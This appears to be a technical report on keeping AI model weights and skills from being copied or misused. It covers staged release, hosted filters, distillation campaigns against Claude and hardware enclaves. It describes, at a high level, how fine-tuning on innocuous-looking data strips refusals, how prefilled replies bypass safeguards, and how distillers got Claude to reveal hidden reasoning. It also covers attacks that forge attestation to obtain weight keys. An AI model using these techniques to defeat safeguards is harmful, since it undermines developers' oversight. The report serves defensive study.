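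The capabilities of open-weight models have risen quickly. On cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A developer that now uses K3.1 Pro as its comparison could publish a model with far greater hacking skills than any model in OpenAI's 2025 study.

There is still a reasonable argument for the marginal comparison. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding the new one prevents little harm, because a misuser can turn to the old one. Henderson and colleagues make a similar point about restricting access to models. The argument is good for a single release today but makes a poor rule for a long series of releases, because each one becomes part of the comparison for the next.

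### Releasing in stages

Tests need not be a company's only evidence. The staged release that Thinking Machines recommends adds experience from real use, and each stage has its own purpose:

- Early access for trusted defenders lets them find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same model.
- Hosted fine-tuning for approved defenders lets them build tools for detecting and blocking attacks.
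- Access to the weights for approved researchers lets them study how the model fails under controlled conditions.
- Monitored public access shows how people try to misuse the model while the company can still block them.

For a company with a specialist model, hosted fine-tuning is probably the most informative of these stages. The company can see whether customers' ordinary training data weakens the model's safeguards or house rules, and it can correct the model before anyone has a permanent copy. But people who intend serious misuse may wait for the weights, which they can use unobserved, so a trial period without serious misuse is only weak evidence that publication is safe.

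Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or stopping, and plans to publish more detailed criteria. A company that adopts this approach should write down its own criteria before the first stage, because stopping will be harder once customers expect the weights.

If a serious fault appears after publication, the company can still remove the download and offer a corrected version. AISI notes that this can slow the spread of the faulty model and make it obsolete sooner.

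## Keeping the weights and serving the model over the internet

If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, customers cannot edit them, compare them with the base model's or keep a copy. The company also decides what happens to each request before the customer gets an answer.

### How a host controls each request

The server first checks which account sent the request and whether that account has reached its usage limit. An input filter, often a small model trained to recognise prohibited requests, then checks the text. If the text passes, the server puts it into the chat template, adds the company's system prompt and runs the model. An output filter checks the answer and can block it before it reaches the customer. The server can log every step.

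| Control | What it lets the company do | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed chat template | Keep customers from inserting special tokens or starting the model's reply | Integrity and secrecy |
| Input and output filters | Block a harmful answer even if the model would give it | Integrity, and secrecy if they also catch attempts to copy the model |
| Logging | Trace misuse to an account and learn from it | All three, but only together with other controls |
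| Rate limits | Slow down anyone who collects answers in bulk | Secrecy |
| Account closure | End one customer's access | Revocability |
| Correction and withdrawal | Replace or remove a faulty version for everyone | Integrity and revocability |

The fixed template prevents two of the attacks described earlier. Customers cannot write the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue, or send the template's opening by itself to extract alignment data. Hosts that let customers write the start of a reply lose part of this protection.

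Filters help when a manipulative prompt has fooled the model itself. The company can also improve them at any time without retraining the model.

Closing an account or withdrawing a model does not affect the answers that customers have already saved. A rival can use those answers to train its own model.

### Fine-tuning without handing over the model

A customer who wants different behaviour can get it through hosted fine-tuning. The provider often stores the resulting weight change, E, as an adapter that it loads only for that customer. The customer's requests then run on W₀ + D + E, while the provider's own model, W₀ + D, is unchanged. If E turns out to be harmful, the provider can delete it.

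The customer's version can still lose its safeguards. In the 2023 experiments described earlier, researchers removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), by Henderson, Qi and colleagues from the same team, explains why screening the uploaded examples is not enough. Some of the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, and moderation tools did not flag it. Fine-tuning on 10 to 100 such examples still made the models answer a wide range of harmful requests.

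A provider can also repeat its safety training after the customer's training, or filter the finished model's answers. Henderson and colleagues considered none of these measures foolproof and concluded that a closed model with a fine-tuning service is about as risky as an open one. This is fair for refusals in the models they tested, but a host, unlike someone who publishes the weights, keeps its logs, its output filters and the power to delete the altered version.

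Screening reduces customers' privacy, because the provider has to inspect everything they upload, at least automatically. Hosted fine-tuning can also make a model output memorised text, as it did in the GPT-4o experiment described earlier.

What customers can download depends on the service. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's customers reach their tuned models only through its API. When a provider tunes a public model, customers may be able to download the finished weights and run them elsewhere. If a company offers fine-tuning of a specialist model that it built on a public base, letting a customer download the merged weights gives the customer D along with E. Handing over only the adapter E reveals much less, and the adapter will not work properly without the company's model.

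### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can imitate a model without having its weights. In distillation, it trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes this as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large model to a smaller one. Developers routinely distill their own models. Distillation becomes adversarial when someone distills another company's model without permission.

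The calculation is the same as in fine-tuning by examples. The rival collects prompts x, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers y. It discards the bad answers and trains its own model, the student, to make the good ones more probable. It can also use the teacher to score the student's answers in reinforcement learning.

The student learns to behave like the teacher, at least on the kinds of prompts the rival used. Distillation does not copy the host's filters, and the rival can leave refusals out of the training data. A rival is therefore more likely to copy the skills a company added than its house rules, which the rival may not want.

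The answers are cheap. Suppose that a rival wants 850 million tokens, about as much text as Barbero and colleagues used when they retrained a model on extracted data. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, it pays

850 × $10 = $8,500

The rival must also pay for its prompts, for filtering the answers and for training the student.

Long specialist tasks cost more per example. Tenet cost $5.92 per task on Harvey's benchmark, so one answer to each of 1,750 similar tasks would cost about $10,400. At Tenet's benchmark pass rate, only about 345 of those answers would meet every point on the checklist. The rival would still have to write the tasks and find a way to recognise the good answers. For a company like Harvey, this work is a better barrier to rivals than the price of the tokens.

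### The campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot AI and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. The exchanges focused on programming, the use of software tools and reasoning.

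Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The companies used resellers, which spread the requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with requests from other customers.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

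The later figures are much larger. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them.

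| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total works out to about 860,000 exchanges a day. The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic said SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax had set up a reselling service through a shell company to collect such records.

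The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment in June. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that in September Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not reply to a question sent outside office hours.

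China's commerce ministry called similar accusations from the US government groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said that some US companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models.

Much of the industry also defends distillation. Willison points out that the open letter on open weights supports it and asks policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate in itself but objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission.

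Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it has described its evidence without publishing the account records, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts. Its accusations have some official support from a joint advisory by three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, which named six companies, five of them also in Anthropic's September report. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models since 2024.

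It is harder to tell how much the copying helped. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that after US officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 this way, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations. Anthropic's newer figures, from September, count what the companies collected but do not measure how much their models improved. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected.

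### Detecting and hindering distillation

Rate limits do little against a campaign with thousands of accounts. The 28.8 million exchanges described in Anthropic's June letter came through almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, or about 26 per account per day. A limit low enough to stop this would also stop ordinary customers.

Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. It also uses classifiers to detect prompts designed to make Claude write out its reasoning. When Anthropic finds a suspicious group of accounts, it tries to identify the organisation behind them before acting, because closing accounts one at a time achieves little. Even closing a large group may not be enough, since Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool after Anthropic banned one of nearly 5,000 accounts.

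Pattern detection is weakest when a reseller records real customers' conversations, because the prompts are genuine and the copying happens on the reseller's computers. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can win the contest against distillation.

A thousand new accounts would stand out more at a specialist company than at Anthropic, because the specialist may have only a few hundred customers, all of whom it knows and has contracts with. But one real customer could still pass the model's answers on to a rival, and a purchase of $8,500 spread over several months would probably not attract attention.

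**Hiding the reasoning** makes the answers less useful for training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a student model learns more from the full reasoning than from the answer alone. Claude returns a summary of its reasoning with a coded reference to the full version. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek got Claude to turn such references back into the original text in a new conversation. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

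With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic began preventing new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before the model's reasoning in a conversation. This extends the idea of a fixed template to the whole conversation. It also prevents developers from editing earlier messages for honest reasons, and customers who see only a summary of the reasoning have less information for checking how the model reached an answer.

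**Blocking answers on valuable subjects** can also deter copying. According to Anthropic, Zhipu AI tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable but gave up because the model's cybersecurity safeguards made the answers less useful. Its staff then switched to copying Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. A company selling a legal assistant could not use this defence, because the answers a rival wants are the ones its customers pay for.

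Anthropic said in February that it was also developing changes to Claude's outputs that would make them less useful for distillation without making the service worse for customers. It has not published measurements of how well these changes work. This is difficult because a good explanation for a customer is usually also good training data for a student model.

### Recovering part of the weights

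An API can also reveal some of the weights themselves. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They targeted the last matrix of the model, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = U · a

Here a is the list of numbers that comes out of the last layer, U is the matrix and z is the list of scores. In one of OpenAI's older models, babbage, a has 2,048 entries and z has about 50,000. The scores can therefore vary in only 2,048 independent ways. Someone who collects enough lists of scores can count these ways and learn the model's width. The same calculation recovers U, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

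OpenAI's API returned only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers combined these two functions to work out all the scores. They recovered the last matrix of babbage and of a smaller model, ada, for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last matrix would cost less than $2,000.

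OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. One defence Carlini and colleagues had suggested was to stop customers from using the two functions together. This would also stop developers from combining them for ordinary purposes, such as getting precise probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

The attack recovered one matrix out of many, so nobody could use it to run the model or remove the model's refusals. The attack does show that a host should not return more numbers than its customers need. Returning only text gives an attacker much less information to use with this method.

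### Theft of the weights

These limits on the API don't protect the model if someone steals its weights. In 2024, the American research institute RAND published a report on how to protect weights. The security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and defines five security levels, each of which should stop more capable attackers than the one before.

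| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Many of the attacks do not involve hacking. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo lists bribery, extortion, getting an accomplice hired, tampering with suppliers and armed break-ins. Nevo also argues that market forces alone will not make AI companies secure enough.

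RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes what the highest level might look like in practice, proposing data centers designed only for running finished models. These would divide the system into strictly separate parts and use data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND says companies could build such data centers now with proven technology. But their connections are limited and their software is fixed, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. They would not suit a company that updates its model every few weeks.

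A company with a specialist model has more reason to fear a criminal group or a bribed employee than a state's top-priority operation, so level 3 is probably a sensible aim. However, a thief who can download the base model needs to steal only the company's adapter. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, copying a 35-megabyte adapter would take about three seconds, whereas copying the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take about 35 hours, during which someone might notice. The company should therefore guard its adapters as strictly as full weights, and should check how its cloud provider and training supplier store them.

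The training method needs separate protection because it is not contained in a single file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach to such methods and identifies 44 ways to steal them. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen may reveal enough. The paper's main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that few people or systems hold all of it. For a company like Harvey, this could mean that the lawyers who write the tasks do not see the training settings, and that no supplier receives the full set of checklists. At the two highest security levels, the measures include isolated buildings and restrictions on staff travel and remote work, which few commercial companies would accept.

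### What customers have to accept

Hosting protects the company but disadvantages its customers. They have to send the company their data, and they cannot see what happens to it or which model produces the responses.

Anthropic's September report says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed the answers to people who thought they were using Kimi. One of these customers was an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, whose requests contained internal code and working passwords from several firms. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot had told its customers that it was forwarding their requests. If the account is accurate, customers who had chosen to trust Moonshot with their data were also trusting a company in another country.

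Jin and colleagues propose a way for customers to check a provider's work. The provider records intermediate results as it trains or runs the model, and gives the customer checksums that commit it to those results. Later, the customer picks some blocks of the calculation at random, and isolated hardware on the provider's side repeats them without revealing the weights. If the provider has tampered with a share f of the blocks, and the customer checks k of them, the chance of catching it is about

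1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If the provider altered 5 per cent of the blocks, 60 checks would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. A purely mathematical proof would need no special hardware, but Jin and colleagues cite a system that takes up to 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion weights. Their own method can show that the provider ran the right model, but not whether it also kept or forwarded the customer's data.

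Customers also depend on the provider to stay in business and keep serving them. OpenAI's fine-tuning customers will lose their tuned models when OpenAI retires the base models. Anthropic may require customers to verify their identity if it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. The power to revoke access protects the provider from misuse, but it is a risk for any customer that has built its work around the model.

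Contracts can reduce these risks with notice periods, limits on how long the provider keeps data and a ban on training with it. This is enough for many businesses. But a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records outside its own network cannot use a hosted model to process them under any contract, and a ship or a remote clinic may have no reliable internet connection.

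## Running encrypted weights on a customer's machines

A hospital may need to run a model on its own machines, but the company that fine-tuned the model may not want to hand over readable weights. One possible compromise is for the company to deliver encrypted weights, which the hospital's computer decrypts only inside a trusted execution environment. Even the machine's administrators are not supposed to be able to read this area of the hardware.

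Cloud customers normally use these environments to keep their data from the firm that owns the servers. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes the promise as privacy and integrity even when an attacker fully controls the system's software. In an on-premises deployment, the model company instead uses them to keep its weights from the customer, who owns the machine and can physically open it.

Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. TDX and SEV-SNP are easier to use, but the company has to trust more software. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Nvidia extends the protection to some of its graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the calculation in large models.

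### Releasing the key step by step

1. **Encrypt the weights.** The company encrypts the file, keeps the key and sends the file to the customer. A copy of the file is useless without the key.
2. **Attest the hardware.** The customer starts the program that will run the model. The hardware calculates a checksum of the program and signs it with a key that belongs to the chip. The company checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and the checksum against that of the version it approved.
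3. **Release the key.** If both are correct, the company's key server sends the key over an encrypted connection that should end inside the protected area.
4. **Decrypt the weights.** The program decrypts them in protected memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a 2026 study, describes a system that combines Intel TDX with Nvidia chips. There, the GPU releases the keys for this link only after attestation has succeeded for both processor and GPU.
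5. **Run the model.** The customer's staff send prompts and get text back. The approved program can include the company's chat template and filters, because removing them would change the checksum.
6. **Renew or refuse the key.** The company grants permission for a limited time. When it runs out, the program deletes the key unless the company renews it.

The company and the customer have to trust different things at each step.

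| Step | The company must trust | The customer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt | Its own staff and key storage | The company to supply the promised model |
| Attest | The chipmaker, and that nobody has extracted the chip's signing key | The approved program, which will handle its data |
| Release the key | The key server, and that the connection ends in the right machine | The company to keep the key server running |
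| Decrypt | The hardware's isolation | The program not to interfere with other systems |
| Run | The program to return only answers | The program not to send data out |
| Renew or refuse | The program to delete an expired key | The company to renew the key as agreed |

A company that releases its key over attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection, could check a genuine protected machine but send the key to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that someone could divert the connection from the first machine to the second. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

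The customer also worries about what passes over the connection. A hospital's network staff, for example, can see that the machine contacts the company, but they can't read the encrypted messages. They can limit the size and frequency of these messages, and have someone inspect the program's source code before they accept its checksum.

A ship or a remote clinic can't contact a key server every hour, so the company has to grant permission for longer. If it grants 90 days at a time, it may have to wait up to 90 days to withdraw a faulty version. The program also needs a clock that the customer cannot turn back.

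Even if every step works, the company loses some of the controls it would have if it hosted the model itself. It cannot monitor for misuse unless the customer agrees to share its logs, and it would not notice if the customer distilled the model.

### CryptoTensors: a key for every matrix

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a file format for encrypted weights. It extends Safetensors, the format many developers use to publish models, so that existing programs can load encrypted models with little change.

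The format uses two levels of keys. Each weight matrix Wᵢ gets its own random key kᵢ, and a single master key K encrypts, or "wraps", all of these keys:

cᵢ = Enc(kᵢ, Wᵢ) and uᵢ = Enc(K, kᵢ)

The file contains the encrypted matrices cᵢ and the wrapped keys uᵢ, but not K. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 399 matrices, so its file contains 399 wrapped keys. These keys and the other encryption data add about 99 kilobytes to a roughly 16-gigabyte file.

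The beginning of the file, called the header, stays readable. It lists each matrix's name, size and position, so a program can find and decrypt one matrix without decrypting the rest. A digital signature lets the program detect changes to the header.

The header also contains a release policy, which sets the conditions for using the model. The program that loads the file verifies the signature and checks the local part of the policy, such as whether the device is approved. It then sends the header and any attestation reports to a key broker, a server that holds K. The broker checks the signature again and applies the remote part of the policy before it releases K.

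Encryption slowed down loading but had little effect once the model was running. The table shows results with Hugging Face's Transformers software.

| Model | Loading time, unencrypted | Loading time, encrypted | Tokens per second, unencrypted | Tokens per second, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 s | 2.7 s | 23.2 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 s | 25.6 s | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2 s | 107.7 s | 10.3 | 10.4 |

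The program spent most of the extra loading time copying data. For one matrix of about 300 megabytes, decryption took less than 14 per cent of the loading time. Zhu and colleagues expect that a better implementation could avoid some of the copying.

A company can also encrypt only some of the matrices. This suits fine-tuning stored as a separate adapter, since the public base model needs no protection. It is riskier when the fine-tuning is merged into the base model, because anyone could subtract the public base weights from the unencrypted matrices and recover part of the fine-tuning.

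Companies can already get tools for encrypting models. Zhu and colleagues name Intel's OpenVINO and Microsoft's Windows ML, which run encrypted models only in certain formats and with their own software. CoreWeave's Tensorizer encrypts models for fast loading in the cloud, but has limited key management. Many companies rely on private clouds or contracts instead.

### Why encrypting the file is not enough

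CryptoTensors protects the weights from people who have the file but not the keys, such as a thief who copies a disk. It does not protect them from an authorised customer, because the program decrypts each matrix on first use and keeps the readable version in memory, which an administrator can read on an ordinary computer.

An authorised user may not need to search the memory, because the software that loads an encrypted model can also save a model in the ordinary, unencrypted format. The local part of the policy doesn't prevent this, since the customer controls the program that checks that part and could replace that program.

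The remote part of the policy is more useful, since the company can run the key broker itself. If the policy requires attestation from a trusted execution environment, the broker will release K only to an approved program in protected hardware. The format can therefore handle the keys, but the hardware must protect the weights once the program decrypts them.

### The speed and cost of protected hardware

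Protected hardware has to encrypt data as it moves through the machine, which takes time. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compares the speed of Intel processors and an Nvidia H100 GPU with and without this protection, mainly using Llama 2 models.

| Hardware | Overhead from protection |
|---|---|
| One processor, SGX | 4.8 to 6.2% |
| One processor, TDX | 5.5 to 10.7% |
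| Two processors, TDX | 12.1 to 23.8% |
| Two processors, SGX | Up to 230% |
| One H100 GPU | 4.4 to 7.5% |

On one processor, the protected models still produced text faster than people read. Protection slowed the models more on two processors, because the machine had to encrypt everything that passed between them and the protection software placed data badly in memory. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, did not fit in one processor's memory, and with protection on it took more than 200 milliseconds per token, where 200 milliseconds is roughly the time a person takes to read a word.

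A GPU is much faster than a CPU, but not always cheaper for the same work. At Google Cloud's prices for spare capacity, generating text for a few short requests at a time cost up to twice as much on a protected GPU as on a CPU. The difference disappeared when the machine handled 128 requests together, and the GPU's relative cost also improved with longer inputs. A hospital that buys its own machines would pay different prices, but the comparison suggests that a small model with few users may not need a GPU.

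Large models are harder to protect because they have to be split across several GPUs. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 17 H100s like the one in these tests, which has 94 gigabytes of memory. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, and Chrapek and colleagues point out that the direct links between H100s are unprotected too, so data has to take a slower route through the CPU. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt the links between GPUs.

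A customer's existing hardware may not support confidential computing. In August 2025, Nvidia (2025) listed support for single Hopper and Blackwell B200 GPUs and for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. It also listed a separate protected mode for eight Hopper GPUs working together. Many older and cheaper GPUs, such as the A100, have no such protection.

Homomorphic encryption could in principle make protected hardware unnecessary. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the customer's machine would never contain readable weights. But each multiplication becomes a long calculation on much larger numbers, and some of the functions in a language model are difficult to compute on encrypted numbers.

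Chrapek and colleagues put the extra time and storage at up to 10,000 times the normal amount. Zhu and colleagues cite a system that needs several minutes for one pass through a model with about 100 million weights. A model makes one pass for each token, so a 100-token answer would take five hours at three minutes per pass. Models for specialist work are often hundreds or thousands of times larger than that one. Protected hardware offers a weaker guarantee than this mathematics, but it is the only one of the two that a hospital could use at present.

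### Devices without a protected graphics chip

Phones, laptops and many servers have a small trusted execution environment in the processor but no protected GPU. This environment is too slow and has too little memory to run a whole language model, so several research groups have proposed dividing the work. The GPU does the large multiplications with disguised weights, and the trusted environment corrects the results and does the lighter calculations.

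Suppose a layer has to multiply its input X by a secret matrix W. The protected area gives the GPU a disguised matrix W̃ instead. The GPU returns XW̃, from which the protected area works out XW. A completely random disguise R would hide the weights well:

W̃ = W + R, so XW = XW̃ − XR

But calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, so the protected area might as well do the original multiplication. A practical disguise has to be easy to undo, so it needs a simple structure.

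Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that seven published schemes use only four kinds of disguise, alone or in combination. With all four together, the GPU receives

W̃ = (W + S + L) · K · P

Here S changes a few scattered entries, and L, like an adapter, adds a pattern built from a few columns and rows. K multiplies each column by its own factor, and P shuffles the columns.

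None of these changes hides the direction of a column well. Multiplying a column with the entries (3.1, 3.9) by 5 gives (15.5, 19.5), which is longer but points the same way. Shuffling only moves the column to another position. S leaves nearly all entries unchanged, and L changes only a few of the many dimensions.

This matters because a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to those of its public base, so the device's owner already has a good approximation of the secret weights. If the same column in the base model is (3, 4), it points in almost the same direction as the disguised column. The owner can use such similarities to work out which column is which and undo much of the disguise.

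Zhou and colleagues tested five of the published schemes and the combination of all four disguises. They assumed that the device's owner knows the base model, can record the disguised weights and has at most 1 per cent as many labelled examples as the original training set. The owner needs only a substitute that works about as well as the original model.

On average, the substitutes classified 90.0 to 90.6 per cent of test items correctly, depending on the scheme. Someone with the readable weights reached 91.1 per cent, and someone who fine-tuned the public base on the same few examples reached 62.5 per cent. For these tasks, the disguises protected almost none of what the company's fine-tuning had added.

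Some schemes regularly change how the weights are disguised so that nobody can study one version for long. This can backfire, because the customer can then compare several disguised versions of the same weights.

The tests covered two older models, BERT-Base for text and ViT-Base for images, and two Qwen2.5 models with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. All the tasks were sorting texts or images into categories. The results don't show how well the attack would copy a long legal analysis or work on a model with hundreds of billions of weights. The tests also covered only how each scheme disguises the matrices, not complete products. But the weakness comes from the structure of the disguises, so a company shouldn't assume that a larger model would be safe.

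Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes columns together and rows together. It reduced the substitutes' average accuracy to 62.2 per cent, about the same as starting from the public base. However, they tested it only against their existing attack and do not claim that it would withstand one designed to defeat it. Their prototype is also slow, taking about 0.9 seconds for one of BERT-Base's 12 blocks, mostly to move data and correct the results.

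### Keeping only the adapter in the protected area

If the base model is public, the company could leave it readable and protect only its adapter. In *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models*, Cai, An and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, PKUS. An ordinary GPU runs the base model, and a trusted execution environment in the processor applies the adapter:

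XW = XW₀ + (XB)A

An adapter contains few numbers, so the protected part does little computation. PKUS also removes the less useful parts of the adapter. To revoke access, the owner destroys the protected area that contains the adapter, and the base model keeps working.

Cai and colleagues report that their method produces answers 8.1 to 11.9 times as fast as running the whole model in the protected area or using a simple division of the work. Its accuracy matched that of ordinary adapters. They tested GPT-2 Large and a Llama model with 1 billion weights, both much smaller than Kimi K3.

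This arrangement suits a company like Harvey, whose training is stored in an adapter for a public model. But the GPU provides the adapter's inputs and uses its outputs. Because an adapter is a simple linear calculation, someone who records enough inputs and outputs can work out what it does. A system for untrusted customers must therefore disguise the inputs and outputs too, which again requires a method that is secure and takes little computation.

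### Physical attacks on the protected area

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot, to access the encrypted data that passes between processor and memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail worked on the newer DDR5 memory, with equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

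*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains the weakness behind Battering RAM and TEE.fail. When the processor encrypts memory, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone who watches the memory traffic can recognise repetitions and gradually infer secrets from them without breaking the encryption.

The most valuable of these secrets is the key a chip uses to sign its attestation reports. Researchers extracted such keys with TEE.fail, in some cases from fully updated machines. A customer who has one can sign a report stating that an approved program is running in protected hardware when it is running on an ordinary computer. The company checks the report, finds nothing wrong and releases the key that decrypts the weights. The researchers also used extracted keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection, which relies on the processor's attestation.

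*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an interposer that stops some data from reaching the memory. The processor then reads the old contents as if they were new, and the encryption does not reveal that they are out of date. The researchers could interfere with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD hardware, and on Intel TDX they could forge attestation reports. The interposer runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install.

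A customer may be able to attack the machine without opening it. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD SEV-SNP that can read protected memory or forge attestation reports, and needs only control of the software that manages the virtual machines. Another software attack, in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), extracts a root secret that attestation relies on from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. A company can respond to an ordinary software flaw by withholding keys from machines that lack the latest update. But a report that a machine is up to date proves little if someone has extracted its chip's root secret.

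### The manufacturers' replies

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company does not plan to mitigate TEE.fail, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also says physical attacks are out of scope.

Intel (2025) said in response to the two earlier attacks that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering when an attacker has physical access. It recommended an integrity mode, available in some newer processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It also advised anyone who relies on attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected. Platform owners, it said, can use certificates to show which machines they control.

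Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. The manufacturers can answer that they stated the limits of their protection in advance. Either way, a model company needs protection against physical access, and AMD and Intel do not promise it.

*TEE Anchor* notes that SGX on Intel's consumer processors resisted this kind of attack because the encryption varied with every write. De Meulemeester and colleagues explain that server versions give up the guarantee that memory is current to handle large workloads. Restoring such protection would require new processors, so an update can't fix the machines customers already own.

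### Who guards the machine

The attacks are less of a concern in a cloud provider's data center, where guards and locked rooms keep strangers away from the memory modules. On-premises deployment lacks this protection because the customer controls physical access to the machines. The customer's administrators also have the control over the operating system that TEE.fail requires.

Most customers have no reason to attack their supplier. A hospital would risk a lawsuit and the loss of its software for a model it can already use. A rival that poses as a customer has more to gain, as does a dishonest employee who could sell the weights. A single success is enough. If each of 50 customers had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be

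1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

The company can reduce this risk by choosing its customers carefully and limiting how many machines may receive a key. It can also require a locked cabinet with seals and regular inspections, or install its own machine in the customer's building. Seals won't stop a determined person, but they make it harder to install an interposer unnoticed. Another option is a third-party data center that both sides trust, if the hospital's rules allow patient records there.

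## Publishing part of a model and withholding the rest

A company that doesn't trust its customers' machines with a whole model can publish the part it doesn't need to protect and withhold the rest. There are several designs for this, and they differ mainly in how much of the withheld part someone can rebuild from the published part.

| Design | What the public gets | What the company withholds |
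|---|---|---|
| Withheld adapter | A complete general model | The specialist fine-tuning |
| Withheld layers | Most layers, readable and open to fine-tuning | A few layers, which run in protected hardware |
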